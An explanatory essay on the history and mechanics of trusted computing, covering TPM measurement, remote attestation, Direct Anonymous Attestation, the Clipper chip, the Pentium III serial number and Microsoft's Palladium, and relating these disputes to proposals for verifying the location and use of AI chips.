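# The trusted computing controversies of the 2000s and their lessons for AI hardware governance

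## How a chip can vouch for the software on a computer

Trusted computing is a family of computer designs in which hardware keeps a record of the software a machine has started. The hardware can report that record to a remote party, or release encryption keys only while the record matches an approved one. The best-known component is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the circuit board of a PC. These designs have led to two disputes, one about home and office computers in the early 2000s and a more recent one about the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Both are about whether a machine should be able to give an outsider reliable evidence about itself against its owner's wishes.

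The older dispute goes back to October 1999, when, according to Hinde (2004) in *Trusted Computing*, Microsoft, Compaq, IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA). Its successor from 2003, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), still writes the TPM standard. In *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, Schoen explained that an owner can switch the chip off or decline to send a report, but cannot make the chip send a false one. Owners had not faced that restriction before. Some online banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers who preferred another set it to identify itself as Microsoft's, and the bank could not tell. A reliable report would reveal the substitution, and Schoen argued that in that situation the design treats the owner as another attacker. Developers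 answered that nobody has to send a report. Schoen replied that people will have little choice once the services they depend on require one.

AI hardware governance raises the same question for the owners of AI chips. Under these proposals, the chips or the servers around them would verify or enforce rules about where the chips are and what they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Some, such as a cloud company's billing records, are ordinary, while others exist only as designs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists what a chip might have to prove: roughly where it is, how much computation went into training a model, how the model scored on a safety test, and whether its operator holds a current licence. Location is the most pressing of these.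 The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes a bill under negotiation in Congress that would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting such diversion. The chip's owner may well be the one with something to hide, so evidence that the owner could edit would prove very little.

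### Hashes and signatures

The method relies mainly on two standard cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which computes a short number of fixed length from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one letter gives a quite different number. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice construct a different file to match a given number, so the hash serves as a fingerprint of the file. In trusted computing, a measurement is the hash of a piece of software, which the machine records before that software runs.

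A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that the message has not changed since. A TPM generates the private key inside the chip and never releases it unencrypted. *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), an IBM researcher's defense of the chip against its critics, stressed this point. Software that has taken over the whole PC can still use the chip to sign messages, but it cannot extract the unencrypted key.

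### Measuring the start-up

In trusted computing, each stage of start-up measures (hashes) the next one before handing over control, because a doctored program that measured itself could report the hash of the clean version. When a PC powers on, the processor first runs a small fixed set of instructions, the "core root of trust for measurement", which hashes the next piece of code, sends the result to the TPM, and only then lets that code run. In the sequence that the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) sets out, the root measures the program that loads the operating system, the loader measures the operating system, and the operating system measures applications. A doctored operating system can send the TPM any data once it is running, but the loader has already recorded that system's hash.

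It cannot erase that fingerprint either, because of how the TPM stores measurements. The chip has a set of platform configuration registers, and software cannot write a chosen value into any of them. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, software can only send in a measurement, which the TPM then combines with whatever the register already holds:

new value = H(old value followed by measurement)

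H is the hash function. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) calls this operation "extend", and apart from a reset it is the only way to change a register. Restarting the PC resets the registers, but it also starts the measuring over from the first instruction. A register in the older TPM 1.2 holds just 20 bytes, which can summarise any number of measurements in the order they arrived.

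The rule is easier to follow with small numbers. This example replaces H with h(x, m) = (31x + m) mod 101, which multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. This function is not secure, but it is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the register starts at 0, the loader's measurement is 12, the operating system's is 45, and the application's is 7. The last two columns show the same start-up with an altered operating system whose measurement is 46.

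| Stage | Measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Loader | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Operating system | 45 | 13 | 46 | 14 |
| Application | 7 | 6 | 7 | 37 |

At the second stage, for instance, 31 × 12 + 45 = 417, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 101. The application is the same in both runs, but the register ends at 37 instead of 6, so the final value shows the change. The order of the measurements also matters. If the first two of the original three were swapped, the register would end at 93.

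The toy function would be useless in a real chip because an attacker could easily hide a change to the software. After the altered operating system has taken the register to 14, the attacker needs only an application whose measurement is 77. Since 31 × 14 + 77 = 511, which leaves a remainder of 6, the register then shows the value expected from unaltered software. With a real hash function, finding such a measurement would take impractically long.

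A final value of 37 shows that something differs, but not what. The machine therefore also keeps a log of the individual measurements, in ordinary storage outside the chip, where there is more room. An intruder can tamper with the log but gains little by it. Anyone who checks it runs the logged measurements through the register rule again and compares the outcome with the register, and a doctored log will not match. (Deleting the log is another matter: the report then becomes hard to interpret, though still not false.)

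The scheme has to start somewhere, and nothing measures the first instructions. The Trusted Computing Group calls the parts whose misbehaviour nobody could detect "roots of trust". A second weakness is that a TPM does not inspect the software itself. Some other component has to feed it the measurements, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. In IBM's early version, the chip sat on a small plug-in board that, by Safford's account, the owner could unplug. If an owner wired such a chip to their own equipment and fed it 12, 45 and 7, it would hold a genuine 6, whatever the PC was running.

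The standard uses a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches that a particular TPM is physically bound to a particular machine. The certificate's reliability against a determined owner depends on how hard the hardware is to open or rewire. Safford wrote that the designers built the chip to resist attacks by outside software, not attacks by its owner using laboratory equipment. Petrie and colleagues want AI chips in enclosures that could resist tampering by governments, which are far harder to build.

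### Sealed storage

The registers can also protect data without involving an outsider. Software can have the TPM "seal" a piece of data, typically the key to encrypted files, under the current value of a register. The TPM will unseal it only when the register holds that value again. In the toy example, a key sealed at 6 stays locked when the register holds 37. This protects the files if a virus has altered the operating system, or if a thief starts the machine with a different operating system. Copying the sealed data to another computer does not help, because only the original computer's TPM can unseal it.

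Schoen called sealed storage an "ingenious invention", though the essay is critical elsewhere. Its example is a private diary on a computer infected by SirCam, a worm of the time that e-mailed people's documents to strangers. If the diary was sealed, the recipient could not read it. If an intruder secretly replaced the diary program with a doctored one, that program could not open the diary either.

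A security update changes a program's hash, just as a virus does, so anyone who seals data has to plan for updates or risk locking themselves out. Sealing can also be used to restrict the computer's owner. A film distributor's player could seal a film so that only that player, unaltered and on that machine, could open it, which would stop the owner from watching the film with other software.

### The signed report

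Remote attestation sends the contents of the registers to somebody else. The party that receives the report and decides what to do about it is the verifier, which might be a bank, an employer's network or an export-control office. The 2007 Trusted Computing Group overview breaks the exchange into six steps:

1. The verifier asks the machine for the values of one or more registers and supplies a fresh random number, or nonce.
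2. Software on the machine collects the measurement log.
3. The same software requests the register values from the TPM.
4. The TPM signs the values together with the nonce.
5. The software adds certificates that vouch for the TPM and sends the whole bundle to the verifier.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, recomputes the register value from the log, and compares the two.

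The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an owner could start the approved software once, save the signed report showing 6, install the altered operating system, and send the saved report, whose signature would still be valid, to every verifier from then on. Because the verifier sends a new random number with each request, the old number in a saved report does not match, and the verifier rejects it.

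Birkholz and colleagues note that the nonce shows the machine signed the report after the verifier chose that number, but it does not show when the machine took the measurements. On a PC that has been running for a month, the start-up measurements are a month old. If an intruder has since exploited a flaw in a running program without loading anything that the machine measures, the registers still hold the values of a clean start.

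An owner who controls all the software on a PC might instead write a fake report, with 6 in the right place, and ask the TPM to sign it. The Trusted Computing Group designed the specification to prevent this. An attestation key, the kind that signs reports, can sign only a digest that the TPM itself has computed. Every report the TPM generates begins with a reserved value, and the chip will not prepare outside data for signing with an attestation key if the data begins with that value. Certificates connect the attestation key to a genuine chip through the endorsement key, which is unique to each TPM and could therefore also identify the machine.

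Together, these rules let the machine's owner run any software and decline to report what is running, but prevent the owner from getting a valid signature on a false report without attacking the hardware or the code that does the measuring. The whole dispute is about this combination.

### Four functions that people confused

A machine might do four separate things that people arguing about trusted computing from 2002 on often treated as a single power over the PC. It can measure software by recording a fingerprint, or hash, of it. It can report the fingerprints to someone else. It can withhold keys when the fingerprints are not the expected ones. And it can block software by refusing to run it. A TPM does the first three, although the main processor usually computes the hash, but it does not control which software runs.

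The TPM specification does not give the chip control over which software runs. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge and the best-known critic, had written that the chip "takes charge" when a PC starts, checking each piece of software and executing it. Safford called this completely false, writing that the chip accepts requests and returns answers, and "does not and cannot control execution". A PC with a TPM will start the operating system that measures 46 as readily as the one that measures 45. Even Schoen listed the idea that such PCs must refuse to run certain programs as a common misconception. Blocking software requires another component that checks it and prevents it from starting, which a manufacturer can add with or without a TPM.

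The distinction between verification and enforcement still matters because the AI proposals include both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign certificates about the work they have done, and separately "compliance-locked" chips that would refuse to run work that breaks the rules. Petrie and colleagues also treat enforcement as an optional addition to verification, so a government could accept verification alone.

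A report identifies the software on a computer but doesn't show whether that software is any good. A register value of 37 might correspond to a virus, Linux, or last night's security update. Under the Trusted Computing Group's design philosophy, a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. A separate process then evaluates the state. For the evaluation, the verifier can keep a list of hashes of programs it accepts, which is exact but goes out of date with every update. Or it can keep a list of trusted companies and accept anything they have signed, which copes with updates but also lets through a trusted company's faulty release. The 2019 Trusted Computing Group specification suggests that verifiers will often need both kinds of information, so that they can reject one bad version without rejecting everything from its maker. Birkholz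 and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice somebody else makes about it.

Safford's correction was right about the chip, but it did not answer Schoen's objection. Schoen's concern was that owners would stay free to change their software, but that doing so might cut them off from other computers they need to deal with. If a bank deals only with machines that report 6, the owner of a machine that reports 37 can still run every program on it, but the bank's website will not respond to that machine.

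## The Clipper chip, the Pentium III serial number and the first TPM

In April 1993, six years before the computer companies announced TCPA, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that would have let the police decrypt its owner's calls. The chip grew out of AT&T's plan to sell a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted conversations. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government worried criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. It persuaded AT&T to replace the box's ordinary encryption with a new system from the National Security Agency, and in return agreed to buy a large number of the boxes at over $1,000 each. Other manufacturers also had an incentive to use Clipper, because US law treated encryption as a munition. Products with strong encryption could not get an export licence, but products with Clipper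 could be exported freely.

Each Clipper chip had its own key, and two escrow agencies each held one share of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, the key for that call encrypted under the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum. Police who had recorded the call would read the serial number, get the two shares from the agencies, combine them and decrypt the conversation. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid block.

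Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, found in 1994 that this check was weak. The receiving chip did not have the sender's key, so it could test only the checksum, and 16 bits allow only 65,536 values. By trying about that many blocks, a user could find one that passed the test but was useless to the police, and then use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access to the messages.

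New America, a Washington think tank, calls this discovery the final blow. Blaze is more modest and thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because a growing database of everyone's keys was an attractive target and because Clipper required special hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* puts most weight on the industry's argument that key escrow would hold back the growth of American technology companies abroad. The commercial explanations seem stronger. A longer checksum would have fixed Blaze's flaw, but it would not have given a foreign customer any reason to buy a telephone that Washington could tap. By 1996 the proposal was dead, according to the EFF, though officials kept reviving key escrow under other names until the end of the decade. (Nvidia would cite Clipper in 2025, when it argued against remote controls in AI chips.)

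### A number in every processor

The next dispute concerned a private company's chip and did not involve encryption. In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III, its forthcoming processor for PCs, would carry a unique serial number. Of the number's 96 bits, 32 gave the type of processor and 64 were unique to the chip. Any program on the PC could read the number with a single instruction. Another instruction switched reading off until the next restart.

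Intel suggested that companies could use the number to track their PCs, and that online shops could use it to tie a customer's account to particular machines. A thief with a stolen password would then also need the right computer. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, argued that the number could not provide this protection. He compared it to a national identity card, which works only if the merchant can examine the card and check that it is not forged. The Pentium III could not sign its number, so a website had to rely on software on the visitor's PC to report it, and the visitor could alter that software.

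Privacy groups worried instead about tracking across websites. A website could already recognise a returning visitor by a cookie, a small file that the site leaves on the visitor's computer, but other sites could not use that cookie to recognise the same visitor. The ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) contrasts cookies with a single number attached to the computer, which would make it much easier to compile a record of someone's movements across the web. On 25 January, Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Privacy International announced a boycott of the chip.

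Intel changed the default the same day. It had planned to leave the number readable and supply a program to switch it off, but the number would have come back on at every restart. Now the number would be off unless users switched it on, CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported. Junkbusters president Jason Catlett agreed that this was better but continued the boycott. Three weeks later it emerged that the setting depended on the PC manufacturers, and Catlett accused Intel of "sleight of hand". An Intel spokesman answered in CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) that every manufacturer would have the program to switch the number off, if necessary on a CD in the box.

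The most careful criticism came from Brian Gladman, a British security consultant writing for Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK). In *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, Gladman (1999) pointed out that Intel recommended two switches with opposite defaults. The Windows program would turn the number off, but the setting in the PC's built-in start-up software would leave it on. Each time the PC started, other installed software could therefore read the number before the Windows program ran, whatever the owner had chosen. In March a privacy company, Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), published a demonstration of the Windows program failing. Intel officials had already conceded, according to Computerworld New Zealand, that malicious people could hack into the program.

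Gladman had no objection to serial numbers in principle and thought they might help against fraud and chip theft, but he objected to Intel deciding for millions of owners, without asking them, that the benefits were worth the risks. Pat Gelsinger, the Intel executive behind the number, saw Intel's job as making the building blocks. He told The Register (1999) that "any feature can be used properly or inappropriately."

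Intel launched the Pentium III on 26 February. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse asked the US Federal Trade Commission to halt shipments, Tech Monitor reported. The Chinese government also objected, for different reasons. Cao (1999), in *The Wolf Has Come*, an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, reported that China's information ministry had ordered domestic PC makers to disable the serial number. Even with the number disabled, government computers with a Pentium III were not to connect directly to the internet.

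By April 2000 Intel had decided to leave the serial number out of its next processor, Willamette. An unnamed Intel source told the journalist Declan McCullagh that the gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep". McCullagh's *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (2000) also reported that Intel was dropping support for digital certificates in hardware, which banks would have liked. Officially, privacy was not the reason. In The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), a spokesman said that security companies had not adopted the number, and Microsoft said it knew of no software company that had used it. Both accounts may well be true, because the protests had led to the number being switched off on most home PCs, which gave software companies little reason to use it.

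### Did the protests produce the consortium?

Intel officially stated that the technologies of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance were better suited to the job than the serial number. Ross Anderson (2003) wrote in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* that Intel had been working since the mid-1990s on putting the functions of a TPM inside its main processors, and that the serial number was the first step. He tentatively suggested that the protests made Intel stop and seek "safety in numbers" by founding an alliance with Microsoft and other companies.

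Intel's plans support part of this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel*, the company announced in January 1999 that the serial number was the first of several planned "building blocks" for PC security, with more to follow in 2000. That September, Gelsinger described the "trusted connected PC" to developers (*Keynote Transcript*, 1999). The security features he presented included a random number generator and smart cards, but not the serial number. Intel seems to have lost its enthusiasm for the number before TCPA became public.

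The claim about the consortium is weaker. The January plan already said that the industry needed to work together. Anderson's own essay describes setting up consortia as Intel's usual method, which it had used for other PC standards such as USB, so Intel might have set one up without any protests. Intel also did not design the TPM alone, since Proudler, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, was the original editor of the specification. *Study on the Impact of Trusted Computing on Identity and Identity Management*, from the European research network FIDIS, says the five companies formed TCPA in January 1999 and opened it to others in October, which would mean they were planning it before the boycott. But the study gives no evidence for the January date, and the companies' press release of 11 October announced the formation as that day's news. The protests probably made a joint standard more attractive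 to Intel than a feature of its own, but this evidence does not show that they caused the consortium to be formed.

They did affect how the companies presented it. In its press release, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (1999) called privacy "extremely important" and said that the specification would let owners keep complete control over the information on their computers. The release also carried an endorsement from Gladman, who had asked the chip makers in a February report to co-operate on security features instead of competing. The alliance did less to meet his request for public consultation, as new members joined under a non-disclosure agreement. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reminded readers that Microsoft and Intel were already notorious for their identification numbers. In April 2000 a critic in The Register (2000) worried that anyone who modified a PC in the "wrong"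 way, for instance by recompiling Linux, might be shut out of the web.

TCPA published version 1.0 of its specification in early 2001 and had about 200 members by 2003, but it worked slowly. Any member could block a decision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Staying In Control With Trusted Platform Modules*, and only IBM had brought products to market. On 8 April 2003 Intel, AMD, Microsoft, IBM and HP announced a replacement, the Trusted Computing Group. Fisher (2003) reported in *Trusted Computing Group Forms* that the new group would adopt TCPA's existing specifications and had invited all TCPA members to join. A few companies, called promoters, now made the decisions. The new structure made the standard easier to finish, but it also led Anderson to complain that high membership fees kept small businesses out.

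### The endorsement key and the privacy CA

The TPM's endorsement key revived the dispute over the Pentium III serial number, and this time the problem was harder to solve. A verifier needs the key as evidence that the chip is genuine, because otherwise an owner could write a program that imitates a TPM and signs anything. But if the chip signed all its reports with the endorsement key, every verifier would see the same public key, and any two of them could compare records and find that they had dealt with the same PC. The Pentium serial number also allowed this kind of tracking, although a program could report a false one.

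TCPA's remedy was to keep the endorsement key out of the reports. The chip signs them with an attestation key instead, and the owner can create as many attestation keys as they like, such as one for a bank and another for a music shop. A third party, the privacy certificate authority or "privacy CA", vouches for each key. The owner's software sends the authority the new public key and the endorsement certificate. The authority checks that the chip is genuine and issues a certificate for the new key, encrypted so that only that chip can open it. The bank can then use this certificate to verify that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, without learning which one.

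The authority itself does learn which endorsement key is behind each attestation key. It can keep a list of the matches, and anybody who bribes it, hacks it or serves it with a court order can use that list to undo the pseudonyms. Clipper's critics had raised a similar objection to the escrow agencies' database of keys. The authority also has to be available whenever someone wants a new key, and it was not clear who would pay for it. Privacy groups complained that hardly anyone had set up such an authority.

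### Direct Anonymous Attestation

TPM 1.2, published in November 2003, added Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) as an alternative to the privacy CA. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, cryptographers at Intel, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, designed DAA so that a chip could prove it was genuine without identifying itself, even if the verifier and the organisation that certified the chip shared all their records.

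The chip first has to join. It deals once with an issuer, perhaps its manufacturer, which has published four large numbers, *n*, *R*, *S* and *Z*. Only the issuer knows the prime factors of *n*. Slightly simplified, joining works like this:

1. The TPM chooses a secret number *f*, which it never reveals, and a random number *v*₁. It sends the issuer U = R^f × S^v₁ (mod n). The random part hides *f*.
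2. The TPM uses its endorsement key to show the issuer that it is a genuine chip.
3. The issuer chooses a prime number *e* and another number *v*₂, and finds a number *A* for which A^e × U × S^v₂ = Z (mod n). Finding *A* means taking an *e*-th root, which is practical only for someone who knows the factors of *n*.
4. The issuer sends back *A*, *e* and *v*₂. The machine adds *v*₁ and *v*₂ to get *v*.

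The machine now has a certificate for a secret that the issuer has never seen:

A^e × R^f × S^v = Z (mod n)

To sign, the machine gives a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the verifier that the machine knows four numbers satisfying the equation without revealing them. It does not show the certificate itself, because the issuer would recognise *A*. The proof is tied to a particular attestation key, so it serves the same purpose as the privacy CA's certificate. The TPM handles the steps that involve *f*, and the PC's main processor does most of the rest.

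If signatures were perfectly anonymous, someone could extract *f* from one chip and put it into a thousand copies of a program, and the verifier would accept them all as genuine. So each signature also contains a pseudonym, N = b^f (mod p), where *p* is a public prime and *b* is a base. The proof shows that the pseudonym uses the same *f* as the certificate.

The choice of base determines whether a verifier can link signatures. Suppose *p* is 23, the bank's base is 2, the shop's base is 3, and two chips have the secrets 7 and 4.

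| Verifier | Base | Pseudonym of the chip with f = 7 | Pseudonym of the chip with f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 13 | 16 |
| Shop | 3 | 2 | 12 |

The bank sees 13 whenever the first chip returns, so it can recognise a customer, or detect copies if 13 turns up from a thousand places at once. The shop sees 2 for the same chip. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, the bank and the shop could not work out that both came from one chip. If the machine uses a fresh random base each time, even the bank cannot link two visits, but it can no longer detect copies.

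Verifiers use a blacklist to reject extracted secrets. If somebody publishes the secret 7, the bank calculates 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and refuses any signature with the pseudonym 13. This also works with random bases, because the signature includes the base. If a thief keeps the secret quiet, the bank can only check how often the pseudonym appears.

### Flaws, repairs and use

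The original design had a privacy flaw. When the chip joins, it also gives the issuer a pseudonym so that the issuer can check the blacklist. The chip calculates each pseudonym from a base derived from the name of whoever is asking, so if an issuer and a verifier used the same name, they got the same base and the same pseudonym. In the example, the chip would give the issuer 13 while proving its identity with the endorsement key, and later give the bank 13 as well, so the two records together would identify the machine. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2012), in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, found the vulnerability with an automated proof tool. They showed that an eavesdropper could exploit it and that, under weaker assumptions, corrupt administrators could too. A small change fixes the flaw by calculating the base differently for joining and for signing, and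 the revised protocol met their definition of privacy.

TPM 2.0, the next generation of the standard, also had faults. Its commands let software choose numbers and have the chip raise them to the power of its secret key, which weakened the anonymity of signatures the chip had already made. Some of the proposed fixes would have allowed a malicious chip to hide identifying information in its signatures. In 2017 cryptographers published revised commands that avoided both problems, along with security proofs.

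With these repairs, DAA is a good answer to the charge that the endorsement key is a serial number, but it hides only the key. A verifier can still recognise a PC by its internet address or by an unusual combination of software in its measurement log. DAA also doesn't address EPIC's objection from January 1999, when Intel first offered to switch its serial number off, that websites could require people to disclose the number as a condition of entry. Similarly, a bank can refuse anonymous signatures, or accept them only from machines running software it approves of. Gladman had asked who makes the decision, and DAA lets the owner withhold a name but gives the owner no say in what the bank demands.

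Few people used direct anonymous attestation (DAA) on PCs. Most new PCs had a TPM 1.2 from about 2005, but little software used its anonymous commands, and Windows came to rely on certificates from a Microsoft server, an arrangement much closer to the privacy CA. The largest deployment was a descendant of DAA called Enhanced Privacy ID, which Intel built into its chipsets and later used to attest software in SGX, its trusted execution environment. A company checking its own servers generally wants to know which one has responded, and for data centres Intel then added a method based on ordinary certificates. It closed the anonymous service in 2025.

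## Microsoft's Palladium, 1997 to 2005

The Trusted Computing Group designed TPM 1.2 partly for Microsoft, which was planning to build trusted computing into Windows. Microsoft called the project Palladium and, from January 2003, the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). In a technical FAQ that July, Microsoft (2003) wrote that the version 1.1 chips then on sale could not support it. A TPM can report which programs a PC has started, but it cannot protect a running program from the others. Microsoft wanted programs to be able to run in a part of the PC where neither a virus nor Windows itself could read or change what they were doing. Microsoft worked on the project for eight years, but the only part to reach Windows Vista was BitLocker, a disk-encryption feature.

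### From films to documents

Palladium began in 1997, when Peter Biddle, Microsoft's contact with the DVD industry, started looking for ways to calm Hollywood's fear of digital copying, according to *The Big Secret* (Levy 2002), the Newsweek article that made the project public. Two Microsoft researchers, Paul England and John Manferdelli, joined him, and the three worked on the idea in time taken from their regular jobs.

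Biddle doubted that software alone could protect a film, because other software on the same PC could always read it out of memory. After a Microsoft briefing in 2002, Schoen reported in *Palladium summary?* (2002) Biddle's conclusion that "a blob is a blob", meaning that a computer has no reason to treat one kind of file differently from another. A hospital that sends out medical records has the same technical problem as a studio that sends out a film, because both want somebody else's computer to follow their rules.

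Adam Barr, who worked on Windows 2000, later recalled an early version called "Trusted Windows". Butler Lampson of Microsoft's research division suggested stopping people from copying DVDs by running a small operating system, used only for playing them, next to ordinary Windows. In 1999 Lampson, England and John DeTreville applied for patents on a "digital rights management operating system". By then Biddle's group thought the design would be more useful for privacy and security than for films. "We came at this thinking about music," Bill Gates told Levy, and added that e-mail and documents had turned out to be much more interesting.

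Microsoft formally approved the project in October 2001 and showed the design to about 37 companies, under a non-disclosure agreement, in April 2002. Levy's article, published that June, described a system that would stop viruses, block spam and let people write documents that could be read only for a week. Microsoft had to correct some of this in its FAQ, where it blamed "some hype in the media" and explained that viruses would still run in ordinary Windows.

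eWeek's *Palladium Talk Riles OEMs* (2002) reported that hardware companies also objected to Microsoft's portrayal of itself as having to prod them into action, saying they had already been working along these lines. Product manager Mario Juarez told the same magazine, in *Microsofts Latest Security Plan*, that Palladium had not come out of the TCPA's work but did not compete with it either. When Microsoft changed the name in January 2003, Juarez said that another company had acquired the rights to "Palladium" and denied that Microsoft was trying to escape the criticism attached to it.

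### A second system beside Windows

Games consoles and set-top boxes protect data by refusing to run software that their makers have not approved. England, Lampson and colleagues, in *A Trusted Open Platform*, wanted similar protection on a PC that could still run any software. They thought it unlikely that anyone could add this protection to Windows. A mass-market operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, much of it in drivers for printers, graphics cards and other devices, and a single mistake in any of them can expose everything on the machine.

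They therefore divided the PC in two. Windows, its drivers and its programs stayed on one side. The nexus, a small separate kernel (the core of an operating system), occupied the other side and ran small protected programs called agents. A thin layer of software, the machine monitor, kept the two sides apart. The division also needed new hardware: a TPM and a redesigned processor, chipset, graphics processor and USB connection for the keyboard and mouse.

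Suppose a company lawyer sends an employee a confidential memo that should stay readable for one week. The employee's PC starts Windows as usual. When the employee turns on the nexus, the hardware puts the processor into a known state, hashes the nexus and records the hash in the TPM. The nexus can start while Windows is running because nothing in Windows can tamper with it afterwards. By Schoen's account, the TPM needs only this one measurement of the nexus, whereas TCPA's method measures each stage of start-up. A Windows update therefore doesn't change the measurement.

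The mail program has two parts. The larger part runs in Windows and handles the menus, the address book and the network connection. The smaller part, the agent, handles the readable text and the keys. When the agent starts, the nexus hashes it and gives it an area of memory that no other program can read. The modified chipset also blocks access to this area by devices, such as network cards, that can normally read memory without going through the processor.

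Before sending anything, the lawyer's program needs evidence that the employee's PC is running the right agent. The employee's agent creates a new pair of keys and requests a signature covering both the public key and the agent's hash. The TPM attests to the nexus, and the nexus attests to the agent. If the lawyer's program accepts the result, it encrypts the memo with the new public key. Windows then delivers the memo but cannot read it.

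The agent decrypts the memo and shows it in a window that other software cannot cover or copy. When the employee types a reply, the keystrokes reach the agent by a protected route, so a keylogger running in Windows would not record them. Biddle wanted these windows to look noticeably different from ordinary ones, because otherwise a malicious program could draw a fake one.

The agent stores the memo by sealing it, so that only the same agent, under the same nexus on the same PC, can open it again. The TPM adds a random number to data before encrypting it, which Schoen called a clever privacy feature. Without the random number, sealing an empty file would give the same result every time, and a program could use that result as a serial number for the PC.

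On the eighth day the agent stops showing the memo, assuming it gets the date from a clock that the employee cannot set back. The employee can alter the agent to remove the limit, but the altered agent cannot unseal the file. The employee could still photograph the screen during the first week, or might get around the limit by attacking the hardware, such as by replacing the PC's memory with memory that an outside circuit can read. England and colleagues did not require protection against hardware attacks, because it costs money and most attacks on users come from software.

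Their design also let an updated nexus keep access to sealed secrets. An update came with a signed statement of the new nexus's hash. The old nexus checked the signature with a public key it contained, then resealed its secrets for the new one. Moving sealed files to a new PC was more contentious. According to Schoen's notes, the program that sealed a file, rather than the PC's owner, chose one of three rules: the file could never move, it could move if the user entered something like a password, or it could move only with the consent of a third party, such as a film distributor.

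### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft promised that users would decide whether to turn the system on and which nexus to run. They could use sealed storage without ever sending an attestation. Linux and existing Windows programs would start as before, because the nexus played no part in starting them. Anyone could write an agent without asking Microsoft. In its FAQ, Microsoft also ruled out "policing functions", saying that NGSCB could not filter content or search for illegal copies and would impose no policy that the user had not approved. Microsoft added that it would never voluntarily build in a back door.

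Palladium's design also included measures to prevent a repeat of the Pentium III dispute. Software would need the user's permission to see the chip's unique key, and the functions that revealed it would work only once each time the PC was switched on. Outside companies would issue pseudonyms, much as a privacy CA does.

The architecture supported most of these promises. Because the nexus would start after Windows, and only when the user wanted it, it could not stop anyone from starting Linux. The promise about policies was weaker. Microsoft conceded in the same FAQ that an application could refuse to run without a signed licence, although the application, not the nexus, would enforce the rule. Levy wrote that users, not Microsoft, would set the policies, but in the memo example the user who sets the policy is the lawyer, and the employee must either accept it by installing the program or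 go without the memo.

The freedom to choose a nexus had a similar limit. Schoen reported that critics expected many services to trust only Microsoft's version. Microsoft could have gained this advantage without breaking any of its promises.

Microsoft was asking for trust on this point at a bad time. In June 2001, four months before the company approved Palladium, a federal appeals court had upheld a ruling that Microsoft broke the law to protect its Windows monopoly. Levy noted that a Windows-only Palladium would strengthen that monopoly, at least in the short run. Anyone could write a nexus, but Microsoft had not announced the licensing terms, and it had not settled its patent policy by the time of the briefing Schoen attended.

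Microsoft promised to publish the source code of the nexus so that outsiders could check it, but even this drew suspicion. The Linux news site LWN pointed out in *Microsoft to reveal Palladium source code* (2002) that other Microsoft executives were testifying in court that making source code available damages security. Jason Catlett, who had helped lead the boycott of the Pentium III, told InternetNews in *Is Microsoft's Palladium a Trojan Horse?* that the company "keeps re-labeling their plans for controlling the world's personal data".

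The other source of distrust was the project's origin in copy protection. In June 2002 The Register quoted the patent on a "digital rights management operating system" and argued that Palladium was the same thing under a new name. The patent describes loading protected data into memory for a trusted application and keeping untrusted programs away from it. Its inventors disagreed about whether it was connected to Palladium. *Microsoft censors Newsweek* (Young, 2002) reported that DeTreville had written to John Young, whose website had published the patent, to deny that it was Palladium. But Lampson's CV lists the patents as work on NGSCB.

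Lampson's account is more convincing, since the patent describes fairly well what an agent does with a memo. But that does not show that films were still the main purpose in 2002. In an interview that Microsoft (2002) published on 1 July, Manferdelli insisted that neither Palladium nor DRM would require the other. This was true, but it could not reassure anyone worried about films. Biddle's starting point was that protecting a film and protecting a medical record are the same technical problem, so Microsoft could not build a system that was good at one and useless for the other.

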